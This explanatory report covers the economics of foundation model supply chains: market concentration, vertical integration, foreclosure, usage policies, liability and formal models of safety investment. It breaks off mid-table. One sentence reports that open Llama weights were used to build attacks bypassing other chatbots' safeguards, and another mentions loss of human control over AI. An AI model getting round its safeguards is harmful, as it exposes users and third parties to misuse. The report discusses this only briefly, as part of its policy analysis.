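# Concentration among foundation model suppliers and its effect on competition over safety

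## How foundation models are supplied and why market structure could affect safety

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains for general use and that other firms adapt to many specific products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models, while thousands of firms, from medical software makers to travel agencies, build on them. A supplier trains a foundation model and provides access to it, and a deployer builds or runs a product on a supplier's model.

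Both the supplier of a foundation model and the firm that builds a product on it can make the product safer. Safety investment means using money, computing power or data, or delaying release, to make harm from a model less likely or less severe. How much a firm invests in safety may depend on how many suppliers there are and whether they also own the products that reach the public.

### From the chip to the user

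The supply chain starts with chips, which Nvidia and AMD design and TSMC manufactures. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, buy chips in bulk and rent out computing power. Suppliers train models on this rented power or on their own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the rest of the work into stages. The supplier collects and filters data, then runs pre-training, which gives the model its general knowledge and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Post-training shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses to do. The remaining stages are building the model into a usable system, releasing it and monitoring how it performs. Safety work is possible at every stage, and different firms may carry out different stages.

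*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the illustrative case of an app that transcribes and summarizes visits to the doctor. One organization trains a language model. The app's maker then fine-tunes it (trains it further on a narrower set of examples) with data from two unrelated hospitals. When a doctor records a consultation, the app returns a note for the patient's file. At least four organizations have shaped that note, though the patient may have heard only of their own hospital.

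The app's maker could get the model in three ways:

- **Direct API.** An application programming interface (API) is a software connection. The app sends its text to the supplier's servers and gets an answer back, usually for a fee that rises with the amount of text. The supplier runs the model, so it can watch for misuse, change the model or cut the customer off.
- **Cloud marketplace.** The app's maker rents the same model through a cloud company, perhaps the one that already stores the hospitals' records. The cloud company deals with the customer, and the supplier stands one step further from the use.
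- **Open weights.** The supplier publishes the model's parameters, and the app's maker runs a copy on hardware of its choosing. The supplier can no longer change or withdraw that copy. Nor can it see what people do with the model, or stop them from training the safeguards away.

Real supply chains mix different arrangements. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud, and that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. Google is vertically integrated, meaning that it owns successive stages of supply: it makes chips, runs a cloud, trains models and puts them into its own office software. The paper's map, which looks much more like a web than a line, draws on more than 13,000 public documents and covers 4,520 organizations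 after filtering. Because the search began from 36 model suppliers, those companies are bound to look central, so the map is better evidence of which organizations deal with each other than of which matter most.

Spreading the work over many firms leaves each with less control over the final product. Hopkins and colleagues note that an update to the underlying model can break the products built on it, sometimes in ways that downstream firms cannot fix. If a new version began to leave drug doses out of its summaries, the app's maker could add checks, wait for a correction or move to another supplier. Moving would involve a switching cost, which is the money, time or quality a deployer loses when it changes supplier. In this case, the app's maker would have to fine-tune again and have doctors retest the notes.

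Information also gets lost along the supply chain. Hopkins and colleagues combined proofs with experiments in two case studies. In one, they found that explanations of an AI system's decisions become less faithful as the chain gets longer and wider. In the other, a supplier's choices about fairness changed the trade-off between fairness and performance that a deployer later faced, even when the deployer defined fairness differently. A deployer therefore starts with safety properties it did not choose and can only partly inspect.

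### Why supply tends to concentrate

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly gives 10,000, and a market of countless tiny firms gives a value near zero. Cen and colleagues use a version that runs from 0 to 1 and get 0.036 for model-related ties between companies, the same as for about 28 companies with equal shares. This figure is a poor guide to market power because it counts documented relationships, giving a small pilot project the same weight as a huge contract. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue shares would show more concentration.

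The main reason to expect concentration is the cost of training, which a supplier pays before selling anything. Serving one more request then costs little. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. That comes to 13 cents per request over a billion requests, and about an eighth of a cent over a hundred billion. Because of these economies of scale, a small entrant with an equally good model would have to charge more or lose money. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can plan a holiday and check computer code. Spending on computing power for frontier models, the most capable of their time, had been roughly tripling every year. If costs outgrow sales, the market has room for fewer suppliers. Korinek and Vipra leave open which will grow faster.

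Scarce inputs favor the companies that already have them. According to one estimate from early 2024, Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data center graphics chips. Large technology companies hold large collections of text and video that others cannot use, and experienced researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power.

Use can also improve a model, since conversations with users supply training data. Korinek and Vipra do not think this is the main source of improvement, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can even benefit if each extra batch of data adds much less than the one before. They take more seriously what they call an intelligence feedback loop, in which the supplier with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster. User inertia also helps the leading supplier.

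How far this has gone is less clear. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier version of the same paper, Vipra and Korinek (2023) saw a strong tendency toward natural monopoly, a market that one producer can serve more cheaply than several could. Fourteen months later they described fierce competition. Sixteen laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, although products running on OpenAI's models still held 69 percent of the generative AI market at the end of 2023. The cost argument looks sound for the frontier but is much weaker just behind it, where open-weight models compete.

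### Who bears the harm, and who can prevent it

Concentration matters for safety largely because it changes who bears the harm when something goes wrong. An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others and does not affect the firm's profit. The more of the harm falls on others, the less reason a firm has to prevent it. Sorting AI risks by victim is therefore more useful for analyzing incentives than the classification by Bengio and colleagues, which sorts them by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

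Some harm falls on the deployer's own customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. In the paper's model, the supplier loses nothing directly, but it still has an incentive to reduce the harm because deployers will pay higher fees for a foundation model that causes fewer accidents. Both can reduce the risk through safety training. The supplier's training helps every deployer, while a deployer's training uses more relevant data but helps only that deployer. Market incentives are most likely to improve safety for this kind of harm, provided that customers notice it and can trace it to the product.

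Third parties are in a weaker position. Someone who loses savings to a scam written with a language model never bought anything from the supplier or the deployer, and usually cannot find out which model the scammer used. Paying customers gain nothing from the safeguard that would have stopped the scam, and some may prefer a model that refuses less. Without liability or regulation, suppliers and deployers bear almost none of this harm. The supplier can do the most to prevent it, by training the model to refuse, monitoring traffic and closing accounts. Cloud companies and deployers can check who their users are. With open weights, the supplier's main decision comes before publication, and it can also affect competitors. Vipra and Korinek describe how programmers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to build attacks that bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

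A catastrophe, such as a large attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design, or the loss of human control over an AI system, would also harm the firms that supply the models, along with their owners and staff. This gives suppliers a reason to be careful, but a weak one compared with the stakes, because a firm's own losses cannot exceed what it owns and it ignores nearly everybody else's. Its caution also achieves less if a rival goes ahead anyway. Deployers can do little about these risks, because suppliers, and governments that choose to intervene, decide what to train, how to test it and whether to release it. Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the analysis, so a result about chatbot errors should not be applied to them.

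Real incidents will not always be so easy to classify. Bengio and colleagues say that one open challenge for policymakers is determining which actors are best placed to reduce which risks. This is harder because developers, deployers and infrastructure companies share only partial information.

### Two opposed arguments

Safety competition, the effect of rivalry on how much firms invest in safety, can work in either direction. Rivalry pushes investment up if hospitals can tell which transcription app makes fewer errors and buy that one. If a firm that spends three extra months on testing loses customers to whoever released first, rivalry pushes investment down. The worst case is a race to the bottom, in which each firm takes more risk than the firms would choose together, because a firm that holds back alone loses ground. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial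 Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgments of 272 experts, expected market forces to push firms into releasing models even when they privately think serious harm is probable. This is one person's opinion, but the worry is common.

Vipra and Korinek set out a case for concentration, in which competing suppliers rush and skimp on safety research to do so. With fewer suppliers there is less rush, society has more time to prepare, and regulators have fewer companies to watch. A large supplier may also bear more of the harm it causes. Suppose, for example, that an accident at any one supplier would cost the industry $100 million in lost trust, spread equally among suppliers, and that a $20 million precaution would prevent it. One of ten equal suppliers would skip the precaution because taking it would save that supplier only $10 million, whereas a monopolist would save the whole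 $100 million and so would pay for it.

The argument is sound but limited. A monopolist takes account of losses that would otherwise have fallen on other suppliers, but it has no more reason than a competing firm to take account of losses to scam victims. The argument also requires the surviving firm to be responsible. Vipra and Korinek are cautious on this point. They note that OpenAI and Anthropic had declared safety a priority in early 2023, but that the profit motive could work against those declarations.

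The case against concentration starts with monopoly profits, which can let a few suppliers build more powerful models sooner than many suppliers with thin margins could. Large suppliers can also use their buying power to corner the supply of chips and talent. More powerful models can do more, so they can go wrong in more ways. Monopoly profits could also pay for safety research, and which use prevails is an empirical question. Customers with no alternatives put less pressure on suppliers to improve quality, and large companies have more to spend on lobbying against rules they dislike.

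Concentration can also lead to shared failure, in which the same fault appears at once in many products because they rely on the same or similar models. If one model underlies search, customer service and medical notes, a bias in it or a successful attack on its training data affects all three. A repair can spread just as widely, at least where the supplier runs the model itself, so the danger is greatest when a fault does its damage before anyone notices it.

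The two cases could both be true, since a monopolist might rush less and still do more damage with each mistake. Vipra and Korinek favor both a market that new firms can realistically enter and safety standards for the leading suppliers like those for public utilities.

The 2024 version develops the competition side further and gives safety only a short passage. That passage keeps the worry that rivals will cut corners but no longer discusses whether concentration speeds up dangerous capabilities. It also adds a conflict between policies. Publishing a model's weights is very useful for competition but may become unacceptable if the model is dangerous enough. In that case, Korinek and Vipra write, governments may have to give up some of the benefits of a competitive market. Both versions argue from incentives, and neither measures how large these effects are.

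That evidence has to answer three questions:

1. How does the number of suppliers matter? Fewer rivals may mean less haste, but also more money for capability and a wider reach for each fault.
2. How does integration with deployers matter? A supplier that owns the final product bears more of its customers' losses, and gains a reason to give competing deployers worse access.
3. Do buyers reward safety? They would have to be able to recognize a safer model, be willing to pay for it, and face switching costs low enough to leave a supplier that falls short.

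## What the theory of vertical integration, foreclosure and platforms implies for safety

Economists developed the theory of supply chains by studying railway bridges, telephone networks and computer operating systems. The theory is mostly about prices, but it also applies to safety, because safety is a quality that some buyers will pay for and suppliers bear part of the cost of accidents.

### Two markups on one model

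Vertical integration can remove double marginalization, in which two firms in a chain each add a markup and together charge more than a single owner would. Suppose demand for an app is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number of units sold, and neither the model nor the app costs anything to run. A company that owns both earns (100 − Q)Q. Its maximum profit is 2,500, which it earns by selling 50 units at a price of 50.

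If the company is split into a supplier and a deployer, the supplier charges a fee w per unit, and the deployer chooses Q to maximize (100 − Q − w)Q, which gives Q = (100 − w)/2. The supplier foresees this and sets w = 50 to maximize w(100 − w)/2. The deployer then sells 25 units at a price of 75. The supplier earns 1,250 and the deployer 625. Their combined profit is a quarter less than the integrated company's, and the price is 50% higher.

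Suppose next that each unit sold costs the supplier 1 in compensation and lost goodwill. A safeguard that removes this cost is worth about 50 to the integrated company and about 25 to the separate supplier, because the integrated company sells twice as many units. The deployer also gains about 12.5, since the supplier passes on part of its saving through a lower fee. A safeguard costing 30 would therefore be profitable for the two separate firms combined but not for the supplier alone, and one costing 40 would be profitable only under integration.

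Integration also doubles use, so total harm falls only if harm per unit falls by more than half. If harm per unit falls from 4 to 3, for example, total harm rises from 100 to 150. That rise alone is a poor reason to oppose integration, because people benefit from the extra use. Buyers value the additional 25 units at 62.50 each on average, so the added use does more good than damage unless harm per unit exceeds 62.50. A clumsy travel chatbot probably does far less harm than that, but a biology model that occasionally helps someone make a pathogen could do that much.

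The same logic applies to complements, meaning products that people use together. Farrell and Weiser (2002), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, give the example of Microsoft's software and Intel's microprocessors. Improving either product increases sales of the other, so each company has more reason to improve its own if it takes the other's gain into account.

How much this matters for foundation models depends on the size of the markups. Firms can remove the double markup by contract, negotiating a fixed fee and pricing use at cost, and competition can remove it too. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra cited observers who thought that the leading suppliers' prices barely covered their variable costs. If so, integration would have had little markup to remove. The argument is stronger when one supplier has a model that nobody else can match and charges per use.

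### Safety for the marginal buyer

A company that sells to everyone at one price judges an improvement by how far it can raise that price. The marginal buyer, who would leave if the price rose slightly, sets the limit. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, Spence (1975) traced the resulting market failure to prices not showing how much quality is worth to the buyers who would stay at a higher price.

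Suppose a supplier has 20 customers and no running costs. Ten are hospitals, which value the model at $90 and an extra safeguard at $20. The other ten are marketing agencies, which value the model at $60 and the safeguard at $2. The supplier does best by charging $60 and selling to all 20. With the safeguard, it could charge $62 and take in another $40. If the safeguard costs $100, the supplier will not build it, even though the customers together value it at $220.

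A supplier can also spend too much on safety. Suppose that ten programmers value the model at $90 and have no interest in the safeguard, while ten hospitals value the model at $60 and the safeguard at $12. With the safeguard, the supplier can raise its price from $60 to $72 for all twenty customers and take in another $240, so it would spend up to $240 on a safeguard worth $120 to them in total. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) finds a similar excess in a model of online platforms, where the users who benefit most from a platform care less about its policing than those who are barely willing to join.

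There is therefore no general reason to assume that a monopolist provides too little safety, even for harm that falls entirely on its customers. A supplier may provide more than its existing users want if it is trying to win over banks and hospitals, or less if its next customers are hobbyists. To correct either error, a regulator would need to know how much the average customer values safety, which Spence argues market prices do not reveal.

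Suppliers often sell several versions at different prices. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, show that a monopolist selling a range of qualities almost always gives each customer lower quality than competition would, because a good cheap version would draw buyers away from the expensive one. For models, the features at risk are those that a supplier can withhold from cheaper plans, such as audit logs or dedicated monitoring. *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988) finds that minimum standards raise quality for buyers who would pay little for it and leave quality at the top of the range unchanged. Safety training is harder to withhold when every plan uses the same model, so Spence's result is the better guide to it.

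### Harm that no buyer pays to prevent

Neither result helps the victim of a scam, because the victim is not a buyer. Suppose, with the earlier demand curve P = 100 − Q, that each use does 40 of harm to strangers and that a safeguard costing 5 per use would prevent all of it. Competing suppliers that sell at cost will not add the safeguard, because any one that did would have to charge 5 more and would lose its customers. A monopolist will not add it either, because it would reduce its profit by about 244.

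If suppliers must pay for the harm, however, both kinds of supplier adopt the safeguard because it costs much less than the damages. In the table, net benefit is the product's value to its users minus both the cost of any safeguard and the harm to strangers.

| | Units sold | Harm to strangers | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, no liability | 100 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Monopoly, no liability | 50 | 2,000 | 1,750 |
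| Competition, full liability | 95 | 0 | 4,513 |
| Monopoly, full liability | 47.5 | 0 | 3,384 |

Without liability, the monopolist does less damage only because its high price keeps half the users away, including those who would have done no harm. Even this advantage disappears if the harm is below 25 per use. With liability, competition is better because it supplies the same safeguard to twice as many people. Vipra and Korinek set out a separate case for concentration, that fewer rivals means less haste, which does not depend on high prices.

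### Why a monopolist might want healthy deployers

Many suppliers sell applications that compete with those of the deployers that buy their models. This raises concern about foreclosure, in which a supplier weakens its rivals by denying them access to its model or worsening that access. In the 1970s, a group of economists and lawyers known as the Chicago School argued that a monopolist usually has no reason to do this. They reasoned that one final product yields only one monopoly profit, which the monopolist can already collect through the price of its input.

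Farrell and Weiser illustrate this with a games console. Suppose competition among game makers gives each console owner games worth $100, while a monopoly would give them games worth only $70. A console maker that took over the games market would have to cut the price of its console by $30 or sell fewer consoles. If it could earn only $20 per user from games, it would lose money on the takeover. If it could earn $40, it would gain, but on the example's assumptions the takeover would also have raised total value. The console maker would also profit from joining the competition if that raised the value of the games from $100 to $105.

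The same argument applies to safety. If careful deployers make a model worth $100 to users and careless ones make it worth $70, carelessness reduces demand for the supplier's model. Farrell and Weiser point out, however, that where buyers cannot judge the quality of applications, free entry could spoil the market for every developer, and the platform owner would then gain by keeping some of them out. The Chicago argument therefore implies that the supplier will choose whatever arrangement users value most, which may be strict vetting. The supplier has no such incentive to protect people whom users do not care about.

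*A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) gives the main reply to the Chicago School, which is that a monopolist often cannot collect its single monopoly profit without excluding someone. In the paper's example, a patent holder that has sold a few licences is tempted to sell more. Each new licence reduces the value of the earlier ones, so buyers who foresee this pay less from the start.

On the demand curve used above, a supplier with two deployers would like to sell 25 units to each and collect the full 2,500. But once the first has signed, the supplier gains by secretly selling 37.5 units to the second. The first deployer expects this and refuses to pay the full price. In equilibrium, each buys about 33 units and the supplier earns 2,222. With nine deployers, it sells 90 units in total and earns only 900. The supplier could earn the full 2,500 again by serving only its own application.

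When more deployers compete, use rises but the supplier gains less from making each use safer, because competition passes most of the saving on to final customers. Removing a harm cost of 1 per unit is worth about 50 to a supplier that serves only itself, 44 to one that serves two competing deployers, and 18 to one that serves nine. This result depends on secret contracts. Privately negotiated deals with large customers fit that assumption, but a public price list lets the supplier commit to its terms. For this reason, Rey and Tirole warn that a rule requiring equal terms for all buyers can strengthen the monopoly it was meant to restrain.

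Farrell and Weiser list eight exceptions to the Chicago argument. They apply unevenly to foundation models, and these four seem the most useful to consider:

- A deployer may turn into a competitor. Netscape's browser was at first a complement to Microsoft's Windows, but it could have made Windows easier to replace, and Microsoft set out to exclude it. A deployer with millions of users might likewise train its own model or switch suppliers without its users noticing. If a supplier had driven out all the independent deployers, a new supplier would also have to build its own applications. This exception fits well.
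- A regulator may cap the price of the platform but not of the applications. When regulation held down the price of local telephone service, AT&T could make up for it by charging more for equipment. Model prices are generally free of such caps, so the exception has little force now. It would have more if governments began to treat suppliers as utilities and regulated their prices.
- Control of applications can help a supplier to charge different customers different prices. Cable companies had a reason to keep video streaming off their networks because it threatened their expensive premium channels. Suppliers that charge by the amount of text can already collect more from heavy users, so they have less need to control the application.
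- A supplier may take the deployers' gains for itself. Farrell and Katz (2000), in *Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets*, show that a monopolist can have an incentive to confiscate what independent firms earn from being more efficient, which weakens their reason to innovate. A deployer that expects a higher fee, or a copy of its product, as the reward for better testing will do less testing.

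All of this assumes that deployers have no alternative. Rey and Tirole find that if an integrated firm's rivals can buy an inferior substitute, the firm will generally supply them to some extent rather than lose the sale. Open-weight models are such a substitute for many tasks. A deployer that loses access to a supplier's servers may run one of these models, and then no supplier monitors how people use the product.

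Customers' fear of foreclosure can also discourage integration. In 1995 AT&T decided to split off its equipment business, a decision Rey and Tirole relate to the fears of the regional telephone companies, which were major buyers of its equipment and were about to compete with it in telephone service. A model supplier that sells its own office software or coding tools may have the same difficulty reassuring its customers.

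### When refusing a rival pays

A simple condition shows how safety and self-interest combine in a refusal. Let u be the supplier's margin on each unit of access that it sells to a rival deployer, and d its margin on its own competing product. If the supplier cuts the rival off, a share D of the rival's lost sales moves to the supplier's own product. Let e_rival and e_own be the expected harm costs per unit that fall on the supplier from each product. Refusal pays if

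D(d − e_own) > u − e_rival.

With u = 4 and D = 0.5, three cases are possible:

| Own margin, d | e_own | e_rival | Earned by refusing | Earned by supplying | Refusal pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4 | Yes |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 4 | No |
| 7 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.4 | 3 | Yes |

In the top row, the supplier refuses to supply the rival because its own product is so profitable. In the bottom row, it would have kept supplying the rival if not for the cost of harm. An outsider sees the same refusal in both cases, and the supplier can explain it the same way.

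A supplier with a real concern about harm will still be far stricter with its competitors than with other risky customers, so comparing how it treats the two can mislead. With d = 7 and e_own = 0.2, the supplier cuts off a competitor once the competitor's harm cost exceeds 0.6. When a deployer in an unrelated business closes, the supplier gains no customers, so D is zero and the supplier tolerates a harm cost of up to 4. Unequal treatment therefore does not prove that safety is a pretext, though competition may still have played a part when the safety problem is real.

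A more informative test is whether the supplier would accept a remedy. Suppose an independent audit costs the supplier 0.2 per unit and lowers the rival's harm cost from 1 to 0.3. Supplying the rival would then earn the supplier in the bottom row 3.5, which is more than 3.4, so it should agree to the audit. No audit would change the decision in the top row. Rey and Tirole's discussion of the defences firms offer for foreclosure suggests a related check, which is whether the supplier actually monitors downstream firms. One defence relies on such monitoring. It is the fear that a badly behaved downstream firm will damage the reputation of the supplier and its other customers, which franchisors often cite to justify strict quality controls.

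Concentration affects the condition mainly through D. If several suppliers offer equally good models and switching is easy, a deployer that loses one supplier will move to another and keep its customers, so the first supplier gains almost nothing by refusing access. D is higher if there are few alternatives or if moving takes months. Private incentives also leave out harm that the supplier doesn't bear, since e counts only losses to the supplier. A deployer whose product does great damage to strangers may therefore have an e_rival of zero and keep its access.

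Refusing to supply rivals is only the most direct way to hamper them. Farrell and Weiser note that an integrated firm can also use interface design, release timing or pricing details. A supplier might give its own application a new safeguard months before offering it to others. Rivals' products would then be less safe as well as less attractive, and the supplier could plausibly say that it was still testing the safeguard.

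### Safety work as a barrier to entry

Besides integration and refusal, companies can keep rivals down by controlling complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides the invention itself to profit from it. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) predicts that a few companies will dominate foundation models because they control such assets. It names six: computing infrastructure, the capacity to serve models to users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and user feedback. The paper also predicts that newcomers will mostly build applications on models that the leading technology companies control.

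They do not expect secrecy to protect the leaders for long. When the weights of Meta's Llama leaked in March 2023, outside developers produced a series of new models within a month. By the end of that year, 30 percent of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Yet people kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

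Azoulay and colleagues list safety among a supplier's assets. They describe safety work as expensive and slow, but also as a way for a supplier to distinguish its product, satisfy regulators and earn public trust. This gives a leading supplier a reason to invest in safety even when no customer will pay for a particular safeguard. But part of the asset's value comes from competitors not having it, so the supplier has less reason to share methods that would make everyone's models safer.

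Strict safety requirements might also strengthen the leaders' position. Azoulay and colleagues suggest this by comparison with web services, where concentration rose after Europe introduced its privacy regulation, the GDPR. Safety testing, like training, has economies of scale. A testing requirement that costs $50 million comes to half a cent per request for a supplier with ten billion requests, and $5 per request for one with ten million. The requirement would change little among suppliers that already spend hundreds of millions on training. It would most burden the smaller companies just behind them, whose competition keeps the leaders' prices down.

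Control of benchmarks also matters, because customers need a way to measure safety if they are to reward it. The companies that sell the models help develop these benchmarks, and each will prefer tests on which its own models do well.

Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for competition might be a "rogue" technology giant that published its models for its own reasons, and in 2024 they saw Meta as the obvious candidate. Such a company might hope to attract researchers, benefit from outside improvements or sell services around a free model. *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, likewise notes that platforms may compete through how open they choose to be. The rogue company would weaken the leaders' power over deployers, but publishing its weights would also reduce safety.

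### Usage policies as private regulation

Suppliers that keep control of their models also write rules for the people who use them. In *Platform Rules*, Boudreau and Hagiu describe platforms as private regulators that use legal, technical, informational and pricing instruments to control who may take part and how. Their cases include Facebook and Roppongi Hills, a Tokyo property development. A foundation model supplier has much the same tools. It can ban uses in its contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, publish guidance on risks and charge more for access that needs closer supervision.

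Enforcing such rules costs money and loses customers, so a supplier needs a reason to do it. Suppose a careless deployer brings in $1 million a year, and a scandal involving its product would cost the supplier $15 million in lost business elsewhere. If the chance of a scandal is 5 percent a year, the expected loss is $750,000 and the supplier keeps the customer. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected loss is $1.5 million and the supplier drops the customer. A large supplier has more business to lose, so it polices deployers more, but only if the public connects a scandal with its model.

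How a supplier charges also matters. Hua and Spier cite Teh (2022), in which a retail platform may admit too many or too few sellers, depending on its fees. A supplier that charges by the amount of text earns as much from a scammer's messages as from anyone else's.

Competition can undermine the rules that companies set for their users. HEC Paris' *Digital Platforms Now Write Rules*, which covers Madhulika Kaul's research on companies such as Uber and Airbnb, reports that competing platforms weaken compliance by encouraging people to get around the rules. In the market for models, a supplier with laxer terms can take the customers that a stricter one turns away.

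Competition from lax suppliers does the most damage to rules that a strict supplier adopted for the public good. Suppose a supplier bans customers who would together do harm H, and a share s of them find another supplier. The ban then prevents only (1 − s)H. If s is 1, the ban prevents no harm, and a supplier that adopted it for that purpose gives up revenue for nothing. The ban is still worth keeping for a supplier that adopted it to protect its reputation, which is protected wherever the customers go.

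For anything a freely available open-weight model does well, s is probably close to 1. It is lower for abilities that only the best closed models have, where a handful of suppliers could enforce a ban if they all adopted it. This is one of the better arguments for concentration at the frontier, but it holds only if none of the suppliers sees the banned customers as an opportunity.

### Liability for what customers do

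A law that makes suppliers pay for harm can give them a reason to enforce rules when the market does not. Hua and Spier model a platform that charges firms for access to users. Some firms are harmful and others safe, and the platform can tell them apart only through a costly audit. Hua and Spier wrote the model for advertisers and online sellers, but a supplier of foundation models and its customers are in a similar position.

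Suppose one customer in five is harmful. Each use of the model earns a safe customer $50 and a harmful one $60, and an accident does $200 of damage. The chance of an accident is 10 percent when a safe customer uses the model and 50 percent when a harmful one does. So a harmful use does $100 of expected damage for a gain of $60, and society would be $40 better off without it. If nobody is liable, the supplier charges $50, which both kinds of customer will pay. It makes $50 on every harmful use, so it does no auditing.

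If harmful customers had to pay even $50 of the damage themselves, they would pay at most $35 for access, while safe customers would pay $45. The supplier would then earn more by charging $45 and serving only the safe customers than by charging $35 and serving everyone. Hua and Spier conclude that platform liability is unnecessary when the firms that do the harm can pay enough for it. It becomes useful when those firms are "judgment-proof", meaning that they have too little money to pay or that nobody can find them, which is often true of scammers but rarely of large hospitals.

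When customers pay no damages, it is best in this example to hold the supplier liable for $180 of the $200. A harmful use then costs the supplier $90 in expected damages and brings in $50, so blocking it is worth $40 to the supplier, the same as its worth to society. At the full $200, the supplier would audit too much because it ignores the $10 that the harmful customer makes. One may doubt whether a scammer's profit should count as a social benefit, and if it should not, full liability is right.

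Hua and Spier also consider customers who can decline to buy. If these customers can see the platform's auditing and bear all the harm themselves, liability is unnecessary and can lead to too much auditing. If they cannot see the auditing, liability helps even when they understand the risks perfectly. Deployers can inspect only part of what a supplier does for safety, so the result supports some liability even for harm to the deployers' own customers. The case is stronger for harm to strangers. Rival platforms may audit too little or, when competition is fierce, too much, and the best level of liability can be lower than for a monopoly.

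Other models make liability look less attractive. In the model in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023), accepting liability would weaken sellers' efforts to make their products safe, so the platform accepts none. Compulsory liability is more likely to benefit consumers if the platform has little market power, and less likely if it also sells its own goods. Zennyo's conclusions differ from Hua and Spier's because the danger comes from a different source. A supplier is well placed to keep out dishonest customers, but if the main problem is honest deployers who test too little, making the supplier liable may lead them to test even less. Foundation models have both problems, which is a reason for different rules for a fraud tool and a medical app.

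Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, in *Platform Liability and Innovation* (2026), study platforms that host products infringing intellectual property. They find that liability can raise or lower the platform's commission and can encourage or discourage innovation. When it discourages innovation, the platform, innovators, imitators and buyers are all worse off. This is a serious warning for copyright disputes, but it carries less weight for fraud or cyberattacks, where the people liability protects are often outside the market.

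Holding suppliers liable for misuse presents two difficulties. First, Hua and Spier note that legal rules can give platforms a perverse incentive to exercise less control. If the law held suppliers liable for misuse on their own servers but not for misuse of published weights, they would have an incentive to publish the weights, and the misuse would continue where nobody could monitor it. Second, liability would do little about a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions of dollars, because most suppliers would themselves be unable to pay the damages.

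## Formal models of one supplier and many deployers

Safety work by a supplier and safety work by a deployer can partly replace each other. A travel agency that buys a well-behaved model has less to fix, and a supplier that expects the agency to fix problems has less reason to fix them itself. Several recent papers model this interaction with a single supplier, leaving out races between suppliers. They disagree about whether a mild safety rule for deployers could make products less safe.

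### How a supplier earns money from safety

Tsoy models one supplier and at least two deployers that sell similar products. Events happen in four stages:

1. The supplier chooses how much safety data to collect (n) and trains its model on them.
2. The supplier bargains with each deployer separately over the fee for access.
3. Each deployer chooses how much safety data of its own to add (k).
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

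Each firm anticipates the later stages, so the solution starts from the last one and works backward.

Using the model makes a deployer's product cheaper to produce but causes accidents that cost the deployer money. Its cost per unit sold is

a + b/N^β, where N = k + n^ρ.

Here a is the cost that would remain after perfect safety training, b is the extra cost of accidents when the model has only its baseline training, β is how quickly data reduce that extra cost, and N is the effective amount of safety data behind one deployer's product. The formula follows research on scaling laws, which finds that a model's errors fall as a power of the amount of training data. With β = 1, doubling the data halves the avoidable accidents. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the supplier's data because they are less relevant to any particular task. With ρ = 0.5, 100 of the supplier's data points help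 every deployer as much as 10 of its own would.

A deployer pays λ for each data point and stops when another one would cost more than it saves. This gives it a target for N:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

A is the rate at which the deployer's profit rises as its cost per unit falls, and it is larger for a deployer that sells more. The deployer counts the supplier's contribution toward the target and collects only the rest. If that contribution exceeds the target, the deployer collects nothing.

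The supplier profits from safety only through the fees it charges deployers. In the second stage, the supplier and a deployer divide the profit from their deal, and the supplier gets a share φ that reflects its bargaining power. A safer model increases that profit, but the supplier has already paid for the safety work by then, and the deployer has no reason to reimburse it. The supplier therefore bears the whole cost of the work and receives only part of the benefit.

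How much the supplier collects depends on whether the deployers are still adding data. If they are, another supplier data point saves them the expense of collecting their own, and the supplier's best choice is n_s. If they have stopped, another point reduces accidents instead, and its best choice is n_b. When deployers pay a flat subscription on top of the cost of running the model, and each supplier data point costs λ_p, the two levels with m deployers are

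n_s = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ)) and n_b = (mφρβbA/λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ)).

The supplier chooses the smaller of the two. Both rise with m because one set of data serves every customer. The accident cost b does not appear in n_s. As long as deployers do some of the work, costlier accidents make them do more and leave the supplier's effort unchanged.

### An example with four and eight deployers

Suppose that a million customers (M) are in the market and that no one would pay more than 1 for a unit of any product. The products are moderately close substitutes: γ, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones, is 0.5. Each unit costs 0.2 to produce, including the cost of running the model, and b is 0.02. A data point costs a deployer 1 and the supplier 0.1. Bargaining power is equal (φ = 0.5), β is 1 and ρ is 0.5. Tsoy's formulas then give these results:

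| | 4 deployers | 8 deployers |
|---|---|---|
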